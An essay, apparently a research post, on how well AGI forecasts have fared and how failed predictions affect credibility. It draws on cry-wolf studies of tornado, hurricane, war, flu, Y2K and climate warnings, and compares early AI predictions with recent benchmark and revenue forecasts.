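Suppose most experts expect AGI in 2040, but one forecaster has private evidence pointing to 2030. She gives the two dates equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2035. If her audience takes this at face value, they can work out that her evidence pointed to 2030, and they will later judge her ability by how close that evidence came to the truth. She thinks 2035 is the best guess, so to seem better informed she wants them to believe her evidence pointed to 2035. To give that impression, she has to shade her forecast towards the consensus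 and announce mid-2037, halfway between 2035 and 2040.

If the audience knows that forecasters misreport the dates they expect, it is no longer misled, but the forecasts become vaguer. In the simplest case, a forecaster can credibly say only whether her evidence points to a date before or after 2040. The audience therefore learns less than it would from an honest forecast.

Contests have the opposite effect. If only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, and hundreds of people are guessing near 2040, a forecaster has reason to move her guess away from theirs. With the same evidence, she would announce late 2033 under Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula for a very large contest, more than a year earlier than she believes. The studies they review found that financial analysts exaggerate in this way when they forecast company earnings.

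AI forecasters face both pressures. A researcher who wants cautious colleagues to respect her may give a later date than she believes, while a writer who hopes to be remembered for predicting the emergency may give an earlier one. People who warn about AI also usually care a great deal about what others do with their forecasts, and may choose a date that they think will make governments act. The theory leaves out this motive because it assumes that forecasters don't care how their forecasts are used.

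In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (2022), Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory about reputation with 94 participants. Participants acting as reporters saw only the outer colour of a ball and sent a message about it. In some rounds this colour always matched the ball's hidden core, and in others it was unrelated to the core. Evaluators saw the message and the core, then judged how likely the reporter was to have received useful information. Reporters earned more when evaluators rated them highly.

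When six balls in ten had a blue core, reporters chose to tell the truth 49% of the time. When eight in ten did, and reporting orange was riskier, that fell to 37%. Evaluators should then have given less weight to whether a report of blue was accurate, because more reporters were saying "blue" regardless of what they saw, but they gave it more.

### How listeners really react

Listeners often change their minds by more or less than they should under Bayes' rule. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), people who were given clues about which of two possibilities was true reacted too much to weak clues and too little to strong ones. The pattern also appeared in sports betting and stock options markets.

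A missed prediction is weak evidence that a forecaster is an alarmist if they gave the event a 20% chance, and strong evidence if they gave it 90%. If people judged forecasters as they judged the clues in the experiment, a miss at 20% would lower their trust from 50% to about 43%, slightly more than it should. A miss at 90% would lower it from 50% to about 16%, when it should fall to 9%, so they would trust the overconfident forecaster too much. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people give too little weight to the number of clues, so they may not learn enough from a long run of misses.

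*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), a study of how people come to trust machines, describes *hindsight bias*, in which people who know what happened think it was more predictable than it was, and *outcome bias*, in which they think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, people with hindsight bias will feel that it was obviously never going to arrive that year, and a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance will look foolish to them.

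Many listeners will never have heard the 20%. If a headline reported her forecast as "AGI by 2027", even a listener who applies Bayes' rule perfectly will treat it as confident and lower their trust in her to something like 9%, when it should be 45%.

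## What false alarms have done in weather, war, health and climate

Weather services give so many false alarms that researchers have had many chances to look for the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms teach people to ignore later warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Many people in Alabama still take shelter when warned, but studies disagree about whether false alarms have made them less likely to. Outside weather, most of the evidence comes from single cases with several possible explanations.

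### Cancelled shocks and icy roads

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, started this line of research with the experiments in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told participants they were about to receive a painful electric shock, then cancelled it. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he found that each false alarm made them trust the warnings less. They could judge the danger only by what the experimenter told them, whereas people who hear a storm warning can also look at the sky.

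In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), students played the manager of a road company over 60 simulated winter nights. LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. Each night the students saw a temperature forecast and, except in a control group, a computer's advice on whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it was worth salting whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. The computer recommended salting once the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. LeClerc analysed 354 students after excluding 34, mostly for implausible answers or for salting every night.

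| Computer advises salt at | Share of its warnings that were false | Freezing nights it missed (of 18) | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance (1.00 = no influence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the computer more as its false alarms fell, but its advice had no overall influence on the decisions of those who got the fewest, perhaps because it had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling students the probability of frost helped more.

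The false-alarm rates in this experiment ranged only from 53% to 68%, so it can't show what happens when a source is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Because the result was mixed, people have described it in opposite ways. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) put the effect in its headline, while some later researchers list the experiment among those that found no effect.

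In an earlier version of the task, LeClerc varied how far the forecasts were from the actual temperatures. When the less accurate forecasts came first, trust did not recover after the forecasts improved. People whose early predictions are their worst may therefore have trouble regaining trust, even if their later predictions are better.

The cleanest test so far is *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), an online experiment with members of the British public. It randomly assigned participants to accurate forecasts, forecasts prone to false alarms, or forecasts prone to missing disasters. In each of ten simulated seasons, participants had 500 points and said how much they would pay for protection against extreme weather. During the first nine seasons, about 57% of warnings were false in the false-alarm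 group, compared with 28% in the accurate group. Everyone then got an accurate forecast for the tenth.

Participants who had experienced more false alarms offered less for protection when a warning came. Chance alone had decided who got the bad forecasts, so the false alarms themselves caused this cry-wolf effect. But it was small compared with the effect of the current forecast, as participants still paid more when the stated chance of an extreme season was higher. Those whose forecasts had missed disasters paid more for protection afterwards, with or without a warning.

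### Tornadoes

The most worrying evidence comes from tornado casualty records. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) estimated how casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 varied with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out false, holding other factors constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

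These effects are large, and they concern deaths rather than opinions. But casualty records don't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed about 800 residents of counties that had had tornado warnings within the previous month and asked what they had done in response. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual share of false warnings did not predict residents' impressions of it.

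The actual false-alarm ratio did predict whether people took protective action. For every ten percentage points by which a county's ratio was higher, the odds that a resident had taken any such action were about 18% lower. Perhaps people respond to a rate they don't know because each needless trip to the basement makes them a little less likely to go the next time. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result, since most earlier research on hazards had found no cry-wolf effect.

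*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) later found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the American Southeast. On average, respondents thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false, while the true figure in their counties was about 87%. The true figure did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the 2015 study's among these respondents, so small samples alone do not explain the result.

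The two teams surveyed different people at different times. The 2015 survey was conducted soon after a warning, when residents could probably remember what they had done. The later one covered a region where nearly all tornado warnings are false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. People there may already have adjusted to frequent false alarms, so a few more make no difference.

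When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% of the respondents in the Southeast said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of those warnings. The 58% figure is probably too high, because people like to describe themselves as sensible. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

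### Hurricanes

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 residents of two South Carolina resorts less than two weeks after Fran. Dow's 1998 presentation, *Crying Wolf: Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings*, reported that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran.

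Fran was the stronger storm, so more people might have evacuated for it if Bertha had never happened. The interviews can't rule this out, because every resident had been through the same false alarm. The reasons people gave are more informative. Among the 21% who said they would not leave for another hurricane, only a few mentioned false alarms, and most of the group had stayed home for both storms anyway.

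Only 6% to 8% of residents named the governor's office as their most reliable source, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. Dow concluded that false alarms had barely affected decisions to evacuate but that officials had lost a good deal of credibility. The survey did not measure credibility before Bertha, so it is weak evidence that the false alarms caused the loss. It does show how people can distrust an official and still leave in time, by checking the storm's track themselves.

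Recent summaries still differ. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that warnings for hazards with a high false-alarm ratio prompt less action over time. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026), in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, conclude that false alarms generally don't reduce people's response, as long as people understand the basis for the warning. The experiments and the tornado deaths make it unlikely that false alarms have no effect, but the surveys suggest that the effect is often small enough for other influences to hide it.

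### Israel in 1973

In the spring of 1973 Israel received intelligence that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war very unlikely. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, was less sure, and put the army on an alert that lasted until August and cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds. No attack came. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was bluffing or had postponed a real attack.

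In early October, Egyptian troops massed along the Suez Canal for what Egypt called an exercise, and Syrian forces gathered in the north. Zeira again judged war unlikely. Israel raised the alert for its regular forces on October 5, but began calling up most of its reserves only the next morning, after a well-placed source warned that the attack would come that day. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon. Israel eventually pushed them back, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died in the war.

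The quiet end to the May alert probably made October's troop movements look familiar. Egypt encouraged this by repeatedly holding exercises and calling up reservists during the year. But Elazar, who had given the false alarm, was not too embarrassed to give another. On the morning of October 6 he pressed for a larger mobilization than the defence minister wanted.

The false alarm may have done more harm by raising Zeira's standing. He had been right in May, but that was weak evidence of good judgement, since anyone who predicts "no war" every time will nearly always be right. By October his colleagues had a recent reason to trust him over the people who were worried.

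The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, put much of the blame on a theory popular among intelligence officers that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons able to strike deep inside Israel. Officers who believed this would have explained away the signs in October even without the May alert, so nobody can say how much the false alarm contributed.

### Swine flu in 1976 and 2009

In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people had the injection that autumn, but no pandemic came. The vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in roughly one recipient in 100,000, and the government halted the programme in December.

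The next administration asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to investigate what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) criticized officials for deciding to make the vaccine and to use it in a single step. If the government had stockpiled the vaccine and waited, it would have lost some time in a real pandemic, but the false alarm would have cost much less and the vaccine would have paralysed nobody.

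When another swine flu virus began to spread in 2009, American officials did separate the decision to order vaccine from the decision to use it. They ordered it in the spring and left the second decision for later. Around 80 million Americans were vaccinated, about twice as many as in 1976, so the fiasco that year had not made another campaign impossible. This is a weak test of the cry-wolf effect, though, because 33 years had passed and people in 2009 could see that the virus was spreading.

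The 2009 pandemic killed well over 100,000 people worldwide, but it was milder than many had feared, and some European politicians accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating. The French government ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people were vaccinated. The health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, was ridiculed for buying so much.

The following winter, the share of high-risk French people who got the seasonal flu vaccine fell from about 60% to about 52%. Seasonal flu was as dangerous to them as before, so the false alarm seems to have made people take a separate warning less seriously, although worries about the safety of the 2009 vaccine may explain part of the fall. France also let its emergency stock of surgical masks shrink from around a billion after the 2009 pandemic to little more than 100 million when Covid-19 arrived. Budget cuts and a change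 in the rules about who should store masks contributed, but for a decade French ministers also had little to gain from risking the criticism Bachelot had faced for overpreparing.

### The Y2K bug

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could read 2000 as 1900. Here the date was certain, but people disagreed about how much would break. American companies and government agencies spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. Some people stocked up on tinned food in case the power failed.

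Very little broke on January 1, 2000. For several hours, an American ground station could not process images from spy satellites. Later that year, a hospital in Sheffield discovered that its computer had miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. These failures show that the Y2K bug could do harm, but not that it would have caused a catastrophe if nobody had repaired anything.

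The best evidence on whether the Y2K repairs were needed comes from places that did little. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that many small businesses, and countries that had started late, also came through without serious trouble, which suggests that the rich countries spent too much. Defenders of the repairs reply that the laggards depended less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed. Both sides are probably right to some degree, since the bug threatened banks far more than corner shops.

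Programmers did not start ignoring warnings about date bugs after Y2K, even though the public may have remembered it as a joke. Many computers count time in seconds from the start of 1970, and older ones will run out of room for the number in January 2038. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had made the main repairs to its core by 2020, without any panic. They could read the code and see what would go wrong, so they didn't have to trust the people who had warned about 2000.

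### Climate deadlines

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, reported that most ways of limiting global warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot required the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Newspapers and campaigners turned this into "12 years to save the planet".

In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and four colleagues objected to treating 2030 as a deadline for climate action. The harm from warming grows gradually, so 2030 is not a point of no return. People who believe it is may give up once the year has passed, or decide that the scientists were wrong. Asayama and his colleagues wanted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to challenge the deadline openly.

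*Apocalypse now?* (2021), by David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University, covers 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the predictions did not mention uncertainty.

Many climate warnings set deadlines for acting, and these are hard to check. In 1989 a United Nations official, Noel Brown, said that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if the world did not reverse global warming by 2000. He did not say that the nations would be under water by then. The world missed the deadline and low-lying countries such as Tuvalu still exist, but we may not know for a century whether 2000 was their last chance. A claim that 2027 is the last chance for a treaty on AI would be hard to check for the same reason.

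Rode and Fischbeck feared that the failures would damage trust in climate science, but they counted predictions and did not measure trust. American opinion shows little sign of a general collapse in trust. Researchers at Yale and George Mason University classed 18% of Americans as "alarmed" about global warming in 2008 and about a third in 2021. Several deadlines expired in that period, including the 100-month deadline that Prince Charles set in 2009. Concern might have risen further without the failed deadlines, and floods and fires gave people new reasons to worry.

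Opponents of climate policy used the failed predictions. In 2019 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against climate regulation, published a list of fifty years of failed environmental predictions. The list probably changed few minds among people already alarmed, but it gave everyone else a quick way to dismiss later warnings.

### What carries over to AI

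The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI forecasts. The average respondent in the Southeast lived in a county that had received 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years, and a tornado warning is usually proved right or wrong within an hour. A forecast about AI can take five years to be proved right or wrong, and few people have lived through more than a handful. Simmons and Sutter's 12% to 29% describes places with different long-run rates of false alarms, so we can't use it to estimate the effect of one missed date.

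The reassuring results are also hard to apply to AI. People in tornado country know what a tornado does, and real ones sometimes follow the warnings, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe of the kind forecasters fear. JungKyu Rhys Lim, who led the surveys in the Southeast, told Nautilus that responses to familiar tornadoes may be a poor guide to how people would respond to something unprecedented, such as a dam breaking.

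Carnation, a small town in Washington state, lies below a dam. In July 2020 its siren and loudspeakers falsely announced that the dam had failed, and residents fled or waited to drown. Seven more false alarms followed in under four years. Each time, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out if an alarm was real, although she knew that waiting was probably wrong. This is testimony from one town, and faulty equipment, rather than honest forecasts, caused the alarms. But the residents' position is closer to that of people hearing about AI, because they had never seen the disaster and had little besides the warnings to judge it by.

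South Carolina's residents could safely distrust the governor because they had the Weather Channel. The public has no equally neutral source on AI. To judge whether a much stronger system would be dangerous, people depend on researchers, companies and campaigners, who would themselves lose credibility if a predicted date passed without an emergency. So a loss of trust that did little harm in a hurricane could do much more harm with AI.

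Responding to AI is also mostly up to governments, so the Israeli and French cases are more relevant than their small number suggests. In both, a few officials remembered an expensive false alarm, and the harm came later, through whose advice they took or what they stopped funding. If 2027 passes without the predicted emergency, a finance ministry could cause similar harm by cutting the budget of an office that tests AI models, and opinion polls would not detect it.

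Politics makes the loss of credibility worse. In April 2026, when a cyclone threatened New Zealand's North Island, some councils in the Hawke's Bay region declared emergencies. One mayor refused to join and suggested the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues think that in disputes like this people tire of the institutions more than of the warnings, and that people then use the warnings against their opponents in arguments about government. AI warnings are already used this way, as the White House's reaction to GPT-5 showed.

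Despite the differences between these cases, people in several of them responded more to the danger in front of them than to the warner's record. More South Carolinians evacuated for Fran than for Bertha, the British participants paid more when the forecast probability was higher, and Americans accepted a second swine flu vaccine when a virus was spreading. If an AI system did serious and obvious damage in 2029, a failed forecast for 2027 probably wouldn't stop people from reacting. But warnings depend most on trust when they come before any obvious damage.

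Failing to warn people can also damage credibility. In the British experiment, participants whose forecasts had missed disasters paid more for protection even when the forecast was reassuring, which suggests they had stopped believing reassuring forecasts. If AI experts played down a danger to protect their reputations and a survivable disaster followed, the public might reasonably stop believing them when they said something was safe.

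Eaves and colleagues suggest that agencies explain their reasons when they issue a warning and publish a review afterwards, whether or not the danger arrived. California already requires public reports after emergencies, covering what happened, what officials decided and how well those decisions worked. No law requires a similar review from people who publish AI forecasts, so outsiders see one only if the forecaster chooses to write it.

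## Whether AI forecasts have run too early or too late

Several forecasters have reviewed their own records and outsiders have graded others, finding errors in both directions. Famous forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s put human-level AI decades too early, but most forecasts since 2024 have underestimated the pace of AI's gains in test scores, mathematics and revenue.

### Human-level AI by 1985

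Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People usually date this forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, found it in a piece from 1960. The forecast is milder in context, because Simon thought people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as driving earth-moving equipment, solving some unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. He was still wrong about what machines would be able to do. He had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early.

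In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote that "within a generation" people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. A more famous forecast comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot, with the right equipment, could explore the moon alone for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* still lists the quotation as Minsky's failed forecast.

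The Life article also quotes Minsky as warning that if computers got control, "we might never get it back", and that they might decide to keep people as pets. Other researchers told Darrach that fifteen years was more realistic than Minsky's three to eight. If the quotations are genuine, this was a warning about losing control of AI with a date attached, and that date passed more than forty years ago.

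I. J. Good revised his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between roughly 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central estimate moved about 15 years later, from 1979 to 1994.

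These men were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The first two periods had both ended by 2022, so nearly three in five respondents were also too early.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much better in 1965, when he argued that the AI methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected to find the argument poor but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to it at the time.

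### What the early misses cost

The American government lost patience with machine translation earlier than with the rest of AI. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating some carefully chosen Russian sentences, and Georgetown's Léon Dostert predicted that useful translation might be three to five years away. Twelve years later a government advisory committee known as ALPAC reported that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text", and that none was in immediate prospect. People had to correct the computers' output, and Georgetown's corrected translations had taken longer and cost more than ordinary ones. Human translators were also plentiful. About 500 were registered for work, and the government had no vacancies.

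Nelson (1967), covering the ALPAC report for *Science*, thought it might give mechanical translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". Hutchins (1996) writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, and that an interest in the subject became "almost shameful". He adds that people can exaggerate its effect, since Georgetown's funding had already stopped in 1963 and a group at the University of Texas carried on until 1975. He also thinks the committee was right that the translations were poor.

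Researchers who had never promised a translating machine also risked losing support. According to a letter at the front of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), officials feared the report might end support for computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, therefore wrote a separate statement asking for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for the field.

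In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical review of AI for the British government, which then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the American military's research agency, cut its AI funding at about the same time, partly out of disappointment and partly because Congress had told it to fund work with a direct military purpose. Historians disagree about whether the 1970s were a bad decade for AI, and Muehlhauser quotes one who calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

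The boom came from *expert systems*, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. One of them helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1984, the researcher Drew McDermott warned at the opening of a panel discussion that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter". The winter arrived a few years later. Expert systems were expensive to keep up to date and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. Cheaper general-purpose computers also destroyed the market for the specialized machines that ran many of them.

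The collapse of the 1980s AI boom had little to do with missed dates for human-level AI. Muehlhauser found that the hype early in the decade mostly concerned narrow commercial products. Researchers had already become cautious about more ambitious goals, and the collection of forecasts he studied contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

Many researchers also stopped calling their subject AI. When Britain restored funding in the 1980s, the money went to "intelligent knowledge-based systems", a name people invented because the government had officially given up on artificial intelligence. Other researchers later preferred "machine learning" or "pattern recognition".

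These researchers lost money and standing mainly because they had promised useful machines. A funder who has paid for a translation can read it and see that it is bad, but when the predicted date of an AI catastrophe passes without one, there is no dangerous machine to examine. People disappointed by a promise have lost something they wanted, while people who escape a predicted catastrophe may feel relieved. This suggests that a failed warning might damage credibility less than a failed promise.

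People who make promises can regain trust by delivering, as the builders of expert systems briefly did, but someone who warns of catastrophe can be proved right only if it happens. The linguists' experience is probably the closest parallel here. AI safety researchers who never predicted anything for 2027 could end up asking, as Pierce did, not to lose their funding over other people's failures.

### What 95 old forecasts can show

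Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 forecasts of human-level AI made since 1950. They reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. The forecasts often differed by fifty years or more. About a third of the forecasts they classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years away, which partly supports the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They found little support for another joke, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of 55 people whose lifespans they could estimate, only 12 predicted a date within five years of their expected death.

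Armstrong and Sotala's widely quoted finding that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data didn't identify who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each forecast was reached, and "expert authority" was one of the options. As a result, people such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. In a post of the same name, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because the data were public.

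After regrouping the forecasts, Armstrong found that 54% of those from researchers working specifically on AGI predicted it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The AGI specialists may have known more, but optimists are also more likely to choose that work.

The people in such collections are not typical either. About 70% of the forecasts Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or one set of interviews. AI Impacts (2015) compared an edited version of the data with surveys and found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. People who expect AI soon have more reason to announce it, which may explain the gap.

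By 2012, 15 of the 95 forecasts had failed, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s. All 15 had predicted human-level AI too early, which was the only way a forecast could fail while human-level AI didn't exist. A forecast made in 1970 for the year 2100 may be far too late, but nobody can count it as a failure yet. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has the same limitation. It lists 23 people whose deadlines had passed by August 2026, and all but one had predicted too early a date. We can identify forecasts that were too late only for things AI has already done.

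### Scores and sales since 2024

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this in October for forecasts covering the previous 18 months. Many of those forecasts come from LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who make checkable forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, and members of the public answer many of the same questions.

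One question concerned FrontierMath, a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. About a quarter are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the hardest quarter can take leading mathematicians hours or days, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The best systems solved under 2% of the problems when the test came out in 2024. LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

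The evaluation group METR measures an AI's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given success rate. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a human expert. An AI with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds on 80% of tasks that take an expert three hours.

| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
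| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Median LEAP expert | 14% | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Median LEAP expert | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual sales rate | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most of the panel's, so the typical expert was even further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how quickly the time-horizon forecasts became outdated. The survey opened on April 20, when the record was an hour and a half, and METR published the new record on May 8, three days before the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI matched the LiveCodeBench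 Pro score that the median expert had expected at the end of 2030.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% on a hard test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that has barely moved may be about to rise quickly.

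He co-founded 80,000 Hours and argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so fast progress supports his case. But he also reports unflattering mistakes, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion that may prove too high. The larger weakness is that the questions aren't independent. Better AI raises both mathematics and programming scores and helps companies sell more, so someone who misjudged the overall speed of AI progress would get all four rows of the table wrong.

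Other surveys give a more mixed picture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills and seven points too high on a test of fixing software bugs. But they expected leading AI companies to reach an annual sales rate of $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains some of the gap, though even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion.

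Forecasts made before 2024 were sometimes accurate too. The 2016 survey's Brier scores showed no large bias, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the survey's overall view of progress "just right". Forecasters have underestimated test scores fairly often, but they haven't underestimated everything. A 2023 review by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

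### A mathematics problem for 2054

The largest recorded underestimate of AI progress was for famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers, all of whom had published at leading conferences, when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

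In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI, that solves the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down. The median researcher's forecast for such a result was therefore about 28 years too late. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

LEAP's experts came closer in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports wide disagreement among them, with a quarter putting the chance at about 81% or more and another quarter at about 30% or less. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing it by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to come up with new ideas.

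In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. Colleagues took this as a joke because he had extrapolated from only two data points. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) now calls the estimate conservative. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

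Schmidt and Szegedy deserve credit for this, but mainly as forecasters of AI's progress in mathematics. Proofs are unusually easy to check, so AI can practise mathematics and learn from its mistakes in a way it can't when running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

### Company leaders and their critics

Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though only slightly. If a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to 18 months.

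Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) marks this forecast as failed, and it was wrong for software in general. But in October 2025 Amodei said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He had not originally said whose code he meant, so his critics and supporters could each interpret the forecast in a way that suited them.

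Elon Musk's record is worse. He predicted AGI by the end of 2025, and according to Intelligibberish he has postponed the date by a year each January. Todd's rule of thumb can't justify a forecast when the predicted date never gets any closer.

AI sceptics have made wrong forecasts too. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations business and writes a popular newsletter attacking the AI industry, said in a November 2024 talk that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that Google and Microsoft had turned to AI because they no longer knew how to grow. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked these claims against the companies' accounts. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Over the same periods, revenue rose 15% and 23% at Google's parent company, and 17% and 18% at Microsoft.

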